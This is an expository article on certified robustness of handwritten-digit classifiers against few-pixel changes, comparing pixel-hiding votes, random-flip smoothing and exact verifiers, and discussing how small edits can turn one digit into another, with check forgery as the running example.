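The certified radius is the largest number of flipped pixels, r, for which a method can prove that the classifier's answer will not change. It varies by image and classifier, so a clear 1 might have a radius of 10 and a sloppy 4 a radius of 0. Studies summarize a whole test set by the certified accuracy at r, the share of digits that the classifier classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

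A bank can't know whether the image it receives is the original. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, point out that a certificate is useful even then. If the received image has a radius of 8 and the attacker changed at most eight pixels, the original lies within the radius, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. (The answer stays the same even if the changes really do turn the numeral into a different digit, in which case it is wrong.)

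Some certificates are exact proofs derived from the network's weights. Others are based on a vote over randomly altered copies of the image. The program estimates that vote from a sample, so there is a small, known chance that the stated radius is too large. With either kind, a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the method may have failed to find a proof.

### Reading a digit from 45 pixels

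In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) train a network to classify digits from images with most of the pixels hidden. Their program picks k of the 784 pixels at random, hides the rest, and has the network classify the result. It repeats this with thousands of random selections and returns the digit with the most votes.

With k = 45, an average copy shows about nine pixels with ink and 36 blank ones. Levine and Feizi gave the network two numbers per pixel, the value s and 1 − s, so that it could distinguish hidden pixels from blank ones. Full ink is (1, 0), blank paper is (0, 1), and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real shade can produce.

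If an attacker changes r pixels, a copy that hides all of them looks exactly the same as it did before the attack, and the network gives it the same vote. The probability that a copy hides all r changed pixels is

```
C(784 − r, k) / C(784, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The denominator counts all possible selections of visible pixels, and the numerator counts those that avoid the changed ones.

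For k = 45 and r = 8, this can be worked out one changed pixel at a time. The first must be among the 739 hidden pixels out of 784, the second among the remaining 738 out of 783, and so on:

```
(739/784) · (738/783) · ... · (732/777)  ≈  0.62
```

At least one changed pixel is therefore visible in about 38% of the copies. In the worst case, the correct digit loses its vote in all of them, and its share of the vote falls by 38 percentage points. If its share was above 88%, it still has more than half the vote, so no other digit can win. The certificate holds however the attacker chose the pixels and whatever shades they now have.

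The required share of votes grows with the number of changed pixels. With k = 45, certifying a prediction against one changed pixel requires more than 55.7% of the votes, and certifying it against eleven requires more than 98.0%. At least one of twelve changed pixels would be visible in 51% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against twelve.

There are too many possible selections to try them all, so the program estimates the vote. It uses 1,000 copies to find the leading digit and another 10,000 to estimate that digit's share, then calculates a lower bound on the true share with 95% confidence. Suppose 8,800 of the 10,000 copies vote for a 7. The lower bound is about 87.5%, which is just too low to certify eight pixels, so the certified radius is seven. To certify eight, the 7 would need about 8,840 votes.

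The 95% confidence applies to each digit separately, so out of 10,000 certificates, up to about 500 could in principle give too large a radius. Greater confidence mainly requires more computing time. Levine and Feizi repeated the certification with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, and the median radius stayed the same.

### How many pixels to show

Showing fewer pixels in each copy lowers the chance that the copy includes a changed one, but makes the digit harder to read. The last column below follows from the formula, and the other figures are Levine and Feizi's measurements.

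| Pixels shown (k) | Accuracy on untouched digits | Median certified radius | Largest radius a unanimous vote could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With five visible pixels, a unanimous vote would certify a very large radius, but the classifier misclassifies most digits. It classifies nearly all of them correctly with 100 visible pixels, but a few changed pixels then appear in too many copies. The highest median certified radius is 8 pixels, with either 40 or 45 visible.

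Requiring the correct digit to keep more than half the vote is stricter than necessary. The correct digit also wins if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the share of copies that can change. For example, ignoring sampling error, a digit with 80% of the vote and a runner-up at 5% gets a radius of six under the first rule and seven under the second. But the second rule requires estimates for several digits, which makes each estimate less certain.

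*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that a slightly refined version of the second rule is the best possible without further knowledge of the network. If more pixels change than the rule allows, the original answer can lose or tie the vote on the altered image, even when the network fits the same vote estimates for the original.

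The certificate is calculated for a network that fails in the worst possible way, so real networks probably withstand more changes than it covers. Levine and Feizi ran the Pointwise attack on 275 digits with k = 45 and needed a median of 31 changed pixels, nearly four times the certified eight. They counted an attack as successful even if it only made the classifier decline to answer. They also described their classifier as more robust than analysis by synthesis, the classifier that redraws each digit, for which they listed 22 pixels. But Schott and colleagues' results for the binary version of that classifier include a median of 36, so the ranking is doubtful.

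### Voting over randomly flipped copies

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) also take a vote over random copies of the image, but they change pixels instead of hiding them. They flip each pixel of a binary image independently with a fixed probability. The network receives every pixel but no information about which ones were flipped.

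Because an attacker's changes now have some effect on every copy, the proof must instead bound how badly any network with the same vote on the original image could do on the altered one. Suppose each pixel flips with probability 0.2, the correct digit gets 95% of the vote, and the attacker flips one pixel. That pixel shows the attacker's color in 20% of the copies of the original image and in 80% of the copies of the altered image. The worst possible network would make all its mistakes on copies where the pixel has the attacker's color, because the attack makes those copies four times as common. Its error would then rise from 5% to 20%, leaving the correct digit with 80% of the vote. That is still a majority, so the prediction is certified against any single flip.

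If the attacker flips two pixels, both show the attacker's colors in 4% of the copies of the original image and 64% of the copies of the altered one. In the worst case, the network would misread all of these copies, plus another 1% in which only one of the two pixels has the attacker's color. Copies of that second kind are equally common for both images, so the network's error would rise from 5% to 65%. Winning 95% of the vote is therefore not enough to certify two flips.

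By the same calculation, a certificate at this flip rate requires more than 87.5% of the vote for a radius of one pixel, 96.9% for two, 99.2% for three and 99.3% for four.

Lee and colleagues binarized MNIST at a cutoff of 0.5 and estimated each vote from 100,000 copies, with 99.9% confidence. The average certified radius was 3.456 pixels. The certified accuracy was

| Changed pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
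|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 92.1% | 77.4% | 53.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 9.7% |

The tiny drop between three and four pixels makes sense if the flip rate was near 20%, because at that rate the two radii require almost the same number of votes.

Lee and colleagues also tried every possible change of one or two pixels to see how much the certificates underestimated the classifier's robustness. The classifier withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of the digits and all two-pixel changes on 92.6%. The certified share was fairly close to the true figure for one pixel, but for two pixels the certificate missed many robust digits. Trying every change quickly becomes impractical as the number of pixels grows.

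Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, the leading method for L2 changes at the time, gave an average radius of only 2.378, smaller than that for random flips. This is partly because an L2 certificate has to cover changes to shades of gray as well as flips.

### Why flipped copies certify less than hidden pixels

Random flips give a median certified radius of four pixels, half of what Levine and Feizi got by hiding pixels. They argue that a network learns more from a few pixels known to be correct than from a full image with unmarked errors. They calculated that, for a color image the size of those in ImageNet, a copy with hidden pixels carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, while a copy with random replacements carries about 51,000, even though both keep about the same number of original values.

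That calculation applies less well to binary digits. A wrong value in a color image could be any of 255 others, but a flipped binary pixel has only one alternative, so flipping it destroys less information. Digits are also mostly blank, which may cause a different problem. If a fifth of an average digit's blank pixels flip, the copy has over 120 stray specks, nearly as many as the digit has inked pixels.

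Bojchevski and colleagues flip blank and inked pixels at different rates. They also certify separate limits on how many pixels an attacker may blacken and how many the attacker may whiten. The certificate gives an ordinary radius of r if it covers every pair of limits that adds up to r.

One experiment on binarized MNIST compared a 20% flip rate for all pixels with a 20% rate for ink and a 10% rate for blank pixels. The second setting certified considerably more digits against whitened pixels and about the same number against blackened ones.

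The gain is probably one-sided because the new rates raise the vote needed for certification more for blackened pixels than for whitened ones. In the worst-case calculation, certifying one change in either direction takes 87.5% of the vote with equal rates of 20%. With the new rates, it takes 88.9% for one whitened pixel and 93.8% for one blackened pixel. The cleaner copies raise the correct digit's vote, which easily makes up for the first increase but only just for the second.

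The gain is larger when the data contains fewer ones. Bojchevski and colleagues also tested a classifier of documents linked by citations, where each document is described by a long list of mostly zeros with a few ones. With a flip rate of 10% for both zeros and ones, the average certificate covered about two changes. With a flip rate of 1% for zeros and 60% for ones, it covered about ten deletions of ones or three additions.

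Their formula is also much faster to calculate. To certify r changes, it sorts the possible copies into r + 1 groups, according to how many of the changed pixels flip. The earlier method could need up to (784 + 1)², or about 616,000, groups for an MNIST digit. For large color photographs, the calculation time fell from four days to 2.5 milliseconds. The speedup matters little for digits, because the earlier calculation already took less than a second on MNIST, its result could be reused for every image, and most of the time goes into collecting the votes.

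### Exact proofs for ordinary networks

Voting replaces the original classifier with a different one, whereas an exact verifier can prove that changing a few pixels won't change the answer of an ordinary network that reads each image once. This is difficult because there are so many cases to rule out. An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels and 320 trillion sets of six.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier verifier, Calzone, which checks large blocks of pixels at once. If no change to a block of 34 pixels can alter the answer, then no change to any four pixels inside it can either. Every set of four pixels must lie inside at least one of the blocks the verifier checks.

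A small example has seven pixels, A to G, two of which may change. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks cover all of them:

```
ABD   BCE   CDF   DEG   AEF   BFG   ACG
```

To check a block, a fast program lets its pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and works out, layer by layer, how low the correct digit's lead could fall. It replaces the network's curved or bent steps with straight-line limits, so it may underestimate the lead but never overestimates it. If the lowest possible lead is above zero, the block is safe. If not, the verifier splits the block into smaller ones and checks those. If a block of four pixels still fails, the verifier uses a slow method that always finds the right answer.

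Larger blocks of pixels cover more sets, but the fast check fails on them more often. For one digit and a six-layer network, Shapira and colleagues' verifier, CoVerD, could use either 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels or 292,561 blocks averaging 34. In a sample, the fast check succeeded on 66% of 41-pixel blocks and 94% of 34-pixel blocks. CoVerD chose the smaller blocks, which it predicted would take 21 minutes instead of 28. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and used about 659,000 checks instead of 16 billion.

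On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at proving robustness to four changed pixels, and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some six-pixel cases, which Calzone hadn't attempted, within 42 minutes. On the hardest tests, with five or six pixels, it finished 73% of cases within the five-hour limit.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to split the problem. Suppose the attacker may change five pixels and the correct digit leads by 10 points. The straight-line limits give the most that each pixel could reduce this lead, and the five largest reductions are 3, 2.5, 2, 2 and 1.5 points. These total 11, which is more than the lead, so the first check fails.

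FocusBranch can then take each pixel in turn and calculate the worst total for any set of five that includes it. If that pixel can do only 0.2 points of harm, the worst total is 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 9.7, so this one check shows that billions of sets are safe. The program splits the unresolved cases by fixing a second pixel, and so on. It can also start with blocks, as CoVerD does, and it samples both approaches to estimate which will be quicker.

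Deng and colleagues tested it on nine small MNIST networks with 100 digits each, and a larger one with ten digits. They first looked for successful attacks with σ-zero, then tried to prove that the remaining digits were safe, allowing 30 minutes per digit. The nine small networks together read 889 of the 900 digits correctly, and their results add up as follows:

| Pixels that may change | Attack found | Proved safe | Undecided | Average time per proof, fastest to slowest network |
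|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 | 806 | 0 | under 0.1 to 12.6 seconds |
| 4 | 158 | 727 | 4 | 0.5 to 82 seconds |
| 5 | 252 | 575 | 62 | 5 to 192 seconds |
| 6 | 335 | 345 | 209 | 54 to 402 seconds |

Together, the attacks and proofs settle every case for three pixels and all but 7% for five. The times exclude digits that hit the time limit, so they understate how long five and six pixels take. Over the MNIST networks and two networks that classify pictures of clothing, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 candidate cases for five pixels. An improved version of CoVerD proved 375, and the original proved 100.

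The proofs let a changed pixel take any shade, so they also cover flips between black and white. But some of the attacks may depend on gray pixels, and those would fail against a recognizer that accepts only black and white, so the number of digits at risk from flips alone could be smaller than the table shows.

Training affects how easy a network is to verify. Deng and colleagues trained an adapted version of one network to be easier to certify against changes to a few pixels. The number of digits proved safe against five-pixel changes rose from 47 to 61 out of 100, but the number that attacks could change only fell from 31 to 30. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from making the network easier to analyze, not from making it more resistant to attack.

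Network size is still a major limit. The nine small networks have 384 to 4,504 artificial neurons. On the larger MNIST network, which has 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved for eight of nine digits that changing three pixels could not change the answer, taking about 13 minutes per proof. Deng and colleagues didn't try more pixels on that network.

### What the guarantees cost

Balkanski and colleagues' greedy search fooled an ordinary convolutional network on 80% of digits with at most seven flips, so no verifier could certify more than the other 20% against seven flips. With hidden pixels and k = 45, at least half of the test digits are certified against eight changes, so seven flips can't change the answer on those digits even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

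This guarantee makes the classifier with hidden pixels less accurate, even on images nobody has attacked. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, it reads 96.7% of untouched digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary network. If errors on separate digits are independent, it reads a six-digit amount correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary network. A bank could send the digits it refuses to classify to a clerk, but it refuses only 0.45% of them.

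Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly flipped copies of the image, also has to run the network about 10,000 times for each reading. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once, and a small digit network runs quickly. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) proposes a quantum algorithm that needs quadratically fewer runs for similar precision, on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. But it stores each binary pixel in a separate quantum bit, so an MNIST digit would need 784 of them for the image alone.

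Exact verification doesn't change the network, so it doesn't reduce accuracy unless the designer picks a smaller or specially trained network to make the proofs easier. Computing time is a bigger problem, because every new image needs its own proof. At the average times for five pixels, certifying a six-digit amount one digit at a time would take between half a minute and 19 minutes on Deng and colleagues' server, which has four high-end graphics processors. A bank could do that for a few large checks but not for every deposit.

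## When the altered digit really is a different digit

A certificate guarantees that a classifier will keep its answer, which helps only if the digit stays the same. Some small changes make any human reader see a different digit, and a classifier that ignores small changes can miss them. In one test, a classifier certified against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel agreed with people on only 12% of 50 digits that researchers had altered by hand within that limit.

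### A 1 with an added stroke

Suppose someone alters a check by adding a short bar to the top of a 1, so that everybody now reads a 7. The correct output for a classifier is then 7, even though the check is forged. A standard robustness test would count 7 as an error and 1 as correct, because it compares every output with the label of the original image.

| What people read after the change | What the classifier answers | Result |
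|---|---|---|
| Still a 1 | Still a 1 | Correct |
| Still a 1 | 7 | Error: the classifier is too sensitive |
| Now a 7 | Still a 1 | Error: the classifier is too invariant |
| Now a 7 | 7 | Correct |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, drew attention to the errors in the third row. They could change the digit shown in almost any MNIST image without changing the network's internal measurements. They attributed this partly to the usual training loss.

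Researchers disagree about whether to call an image adversarial when the alteration turns it into a different digit. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the term only for changes that keep the true label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images within a given perturbation limit into those that keep the true label and those that don't. Both approaches need people to judge whether the image now shows a different digit, because a program can measure only how much the image has changed.

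### Changing the digit without consulting the classifier

A year later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built such images automatically and tested them on people. Their method never consults the classifier. To change an 8 by altering few pixels, for example, it

1. compares the 8 with every training image of another digit, after rotating, shifting, shearing and resizing those images slightly, and picks the one that differs in the fewest pixels, say a 3
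2. marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the range, and groups them into clusters
3. applies every combination of clusters to the 8, and uses an image generator trained on digits to judge which result looks most like a real digit.

The last step avoids unnecessary changes. Erasing the left side of the 8 may be enough to make a 3, so its bottom need not be lengthened too. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average. Over 1,000 images, the method changed a median of 25 pixels.

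A second method shades the image instead. It picks a target digit that tends to give convincing results (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and shifts every pixel's value toward the target by at most 0.3.

Jacobsen and colleagues altered 100 random test digits in two ways, by changing pixels and by shading, and showed the results to 40 people, mixed with 100 unaltered digits. Everybody read 98 of the unaltered digits correctly, and more than 90% of viewers got the other two right. For 48 of the 100 digits with changed pixels, at least 70% of viewers agreed on the same new digit. For 34, at least 70% still read the original, and the other 18 produced no such agreement. With shading, viewers agreed on a new digit for only 14 images and on the original for 74, and the other 12 produced no such agreement.

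The paper also gives success rates of 55% and 21%, apparently because it counts a digit as changed there if the most common reading was a new one. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the classifiers only on these successes:

| Classifier | Agreement with people, changed pixels | Agreement with people, shading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis, gray | 58% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis, binary | 47% | 0% |
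| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% |
| Designed to resist changes to a few pixels | 38% | 0% |

They concluded that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to this kind of error than ordinary ones, but the table supports that only weakly. The first column covers only about 55 images, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, and in the second column the ordinary network does as badly as the rest. The figure for L2 training is strikingly low, but these changes were larger than that network was meant to withstand.

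The follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, strengthens the case. It lists 80% and 33% for an undefended network, well above the figures for robust networks.

### Two digits that a cutoff makes identical

Binarization produces excessive invariance without any training, because the cutoff can remove gray strokes that a person sees. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of MNIST images, such as a 1 and a 4, that look completely different to people and become identical after thresholding at 0.5. A small made-up version looks like this:

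```
a 1                  people read a 4          both after the cutoff

0  0  0  1  0        0.4  0    0    1  0      0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0        0.4  0    0    1  0      0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0        0.4  0.4  0.4  1  0.4    0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0        0    0    0    1  0      0  0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1  0        0    0    0    1  0      0  0  0  1  0
```

Let B be the thresholding step and F any classifier that comes after it. If B(x) = B(x′), then F(B(x)) = F(B(x′)), because F receives the same list of zeros and ones both times. If the classifier reads the first image correctly, it must therefore misread the second. A bigger network or better training can't help, because thresholding has already removed the information that distinguishes the 4 from the 1.

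Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 would keep these strokes, but it would also turn more smudges and shadows black, and an attacker could draw at 0.25 instead. A program could also check the gray image before thresholding it. Grays in MNIST mostly lie along the edges of strokes, so a whole stroke at 0.4 on blank paper should be easy to detect.

### Why constancy can guarantee an error

The same reasoning applies to any classifier that keeps its answer within a fixed distance of an image, which can be called its protected distance. The tradeoff argument in the 2020 paper comes down to this:

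1. People read image A as a 3 and image B as a 5.
2. A and B are no further apart than the protected distance.
3. The classifier gives every image within that distance of A the same answer as A.
4. It therefore gives A and B the same answer, and at least one of the answers is wrong.

The conclusion holds for any classifier, so better training cannot avoid it. It requires only that two images within the protected distance of each other can show different digits, which is clearly true when that distance is large. For example, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

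The distance between two different digits also limits their certified radii. Suppose A is a 3 and B is a 5, and the two binary images differ in 20 pixels. Flipping ten of those pixels in A gives an image ten flips from each. If A and B both had a certified radius of ten, the classifier would have to label that image both a 3 and a 5, so at least one of them must have a smaller radius.

Levine and Feizi certified a median radius of eight pixels by hiding pixels, which is small enough to avoid a collision for this pair. Claims of much greater robustness are more doubtful. Schott and colleagues typically had to change 36 pixels to fool the binary version of analysis by synthesis, while Jacobsen and colleagues typically changed only 25 in trying to make a new digit. If a classifier had correctly labeled one of those images as the new digit, a robustness test would have counted it as a successful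 attack at 25 pixels. Some of the high score for binary analysis by synthesis may therefore reflect a failure to detect real changes of digit.

A better measure of distance, one that always put two 3s closer together than a 3 and a 5, would solve the problem in principle. But anyone who had such a measure could read any image by comparing it with one labeled example of each digit, so finding the measure is as hard as building a perfect digit reader. The 2020 paper proves a version of this.

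### A certified classifier and a pixel editor

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues then tested the argument on a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity limit of 0.4. They altered digits within that limit, automatically and by hand, and asked people what they saw.

People gave 37% of the automatically altered digits a new label. The classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). People gave 88% of the handmade images a new label, and the classifier agreed with people on 12%. People still read the same share, 12%, as the original digit, so the classifier seems to have missed almost every real change.

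The certificate was valid because it guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same, and it did. The mistake was assuming that a change of up to 0.4 can't produce a different digit. At that limit, blank paper can darken to 0.4 and full ink can fade to 0.6, so an editor can make new strokes nearly as dark as the old ones. At a limit of 0.5, paper and ink can become the same gray. A uniformly gray image is then within the limit of every possible digit image, so no classifier can give two digits different labels and keep both labels constant within the limit.

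The handmade images show that most of the digits the researchers tried can be altered into a different digit, but not how often this would happen by accident or how many such alterations a forger would find useful.

### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for invariance to larger changes. Unlike an ordinary attack, Borji's forces the change to be large and tries to preserve the classifier's answer. At each step, it adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for the correct digit, then pushes the image further from the original if it is still too close. On MNIST, the L2 size of the change reached about 11, as much as flipping 121 pixels, and the classifiers still gave the original answer with a confidence of nearly 1.

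The defenses made no difference by Borji's measure. The MNIST models' accuracy under ordinary attacks ranged from 0% to 86%, but the new attack succeeded every time on all of them.

For digits, though, the word "success" is misleading. Borji tested the altered images on a second network that the attack hadn't used. That network's accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, and Borji concludes that the digits remained broadly recognizable, but didn't test people on them. If people can still read a 7, a classifier that answers 7 is correct, and a defense that "resisted" the attack would make things worse.

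The attack did make color photographs unrecognizable. In a pilot with five people, the share of CIFAR-10 images they identified correctly fell from 85% for untouched images to 8% for the most heavily altered ones. The network under attack still gave every image its original label, and an adversarially trained network behaved the same way. Five people is a very small sample, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance.

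Unlike a 1 that has become a 7, these photographs don't show a new object. A classifier should decline to label them, but Borji's results suggest that one relying on confidence scores wouldn't. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of the CIFAR-10 images, while one that compared the network's internal measurements with those for normal images flagged all of them. That detector's detection rate also fell to 0% once the attack was adapted to evade it.

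### Would a smaller protected distance be enough?

The obvious reply is that a limit of 0.4 is too large. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the best version of this reply. It reports that the smallest L-infinity distance between MNIST images of different digits was 0.737 within the training set and 0.812 between the test and training sets. It lists 0.1 as a typical attack limit.

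They also prove that if different classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be accurate without small changes to an image altering its answer. Suppose the classifier picks the digit whose nearest possible example is closest to the new image. If different digits are always at least 2r apart, an image less than r away from a 3 is still closer to that 3 than to any other digit. For a separation of 0.737, r is about 0.37. By this reasoning, even the common limit of 0.3 is safe, and the loss of accuracy that often accompanies robust training comes from the training methods.

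But the proof needs the distances between all possible digits, and Yang and colleagues measured only those in the dataset, as they acknowledge. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also notes that separation only checks whether a sample from another class lies within the radius. In the human studies, people gave a new label to 21% to 26% of the images altered at a limit of 0.3, which the dataset figures suggest is safe. People could read these images, but they weren't in MNIST, so the measured distances didn't include them.

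L-infinity separation is also a weak test for binary digits because it doesn't measure how many pixels differ. A 1 and a 7 that differ only by a short bar would count as perfectly separated.

Keeping the limit at 0.1 probably rules out most real changes of digit, since new strokes could be no darker than 0.1 while the original strokes would stay at 0.9 or above. This removes the guaranteed error, but a classifier can keep giving the same answer even when an image changes by much more than the limit used in training. In the 2020 experiments, training with even modest limits made classifiers more likely to miss real changes. An attacker can also exceed the limit.

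Limits that look modest can also be too large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a small human study to estimate that about 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs attacked at the standard limit of 8/255 no longer fit their original labels.

### Training on both kinds of change

Instead of relying on distance alone, a trainer can show the classifier which small changes matter. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small convolutional network on PGD attacks and on 500 images altered by the automatic method from 2020. They tested it on 100 of the handmade images:

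| Training | Untouched digits | PGD attacks (0.3) | Agreement with people on handmade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of change at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

(The 99.9% is suspiciously high for a small network, since even a ResNet-18 reads about 99.6%.)

PGD training lowered agreement with people by 22 points, which supports the 2020 paper's main claim. Training on both kinds of change recovered more than half of that loss but did ten points worse against PGD. Which one a bank should choose depends on the attacks it expects. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few test images and the results fluctuated during training.

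The automatic method often gives altered images the wrong label. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network on those labels, its accuracy on untouched digits fell to 7.9%, worse than guessing. They got usable results only after asking ten people to label all 500 images and using the most common answer for each.

### Measuring where people change their minds

Setting a defensible protected distance for digits would require many more judgments like these. Researchers would take real black-and-white digits, search for the most effective two, four, eight or sixteen flips, and record when people start to read something else. The distance would have to be below the smallest number of flips that changes the reading. It would probably have to vary by digit, since Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs much easier to convert than others. Turning a 1 into a 7 by adding a short bar can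 take far fewer flips than turning a 0 into a 4.

The largest relevant collection so far is variMNIST, from *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They used an image generator to make deliberately ambiguous digits, such as ones between a 3 and a 7, and asked 400 people to read them. After excluding 154 participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers for 19,943 images. More than half the images received conflicting answers.

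Each image has about six answers, so a single careless click can make a digit look ambiguous. The images also come from a generator, so they don't show how many flips separate a particular handwritten digit from another reading. But the answers are useful for training. After Wei and colleagues trained one network on them, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74, with no significant loss of accuracy on MNIST. Such a network could help pick out the altered digits most worth showing to people.

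### A correct reading of a forged check

Even a classifier that agreed with people on every image wouldn't detect forgery. If a thief adds a bar to a 1 on a check to make it a 7, the classifier would correctly read it as a 7. The digit's shape may not reveal the alteration, because an honest customer could have written an identical 7.

An overly invariant classifier might still output 1, the digit the payer wrote. It would do so by luck, without detecting the fraud, because it would also misread a genuine 7 that looked the same.

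Defenses against misreadings and pen alterations therefore need different information. A second reader, human or machine, can catch a misreading because the right answer is still on the paper. After a pen alteration, the original amount may survive only in the payer's own record. The amount in words can help if the thief changed only the digits, but a careful thief would change both.

Researchers treat the detection of altered handwriting as a separate task, for example in *Altered Handwritten Text Detection in Document Images Using Deep Learning* by Patil, Palaiahnakote and colleagues. IDRBT, an Indian banking research institute, built a set of images from 112 checks to study words added with a similar pen. Two of nine volunteers wrote on each check, using two different pens of the same color chosen from seven blue and seven black pens.

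A digit reader discards slight differences in ink when it converts the scan to black and white. Two blue pens then look the same, so a program that checks for a second pen has to examine the color image before this conversion.
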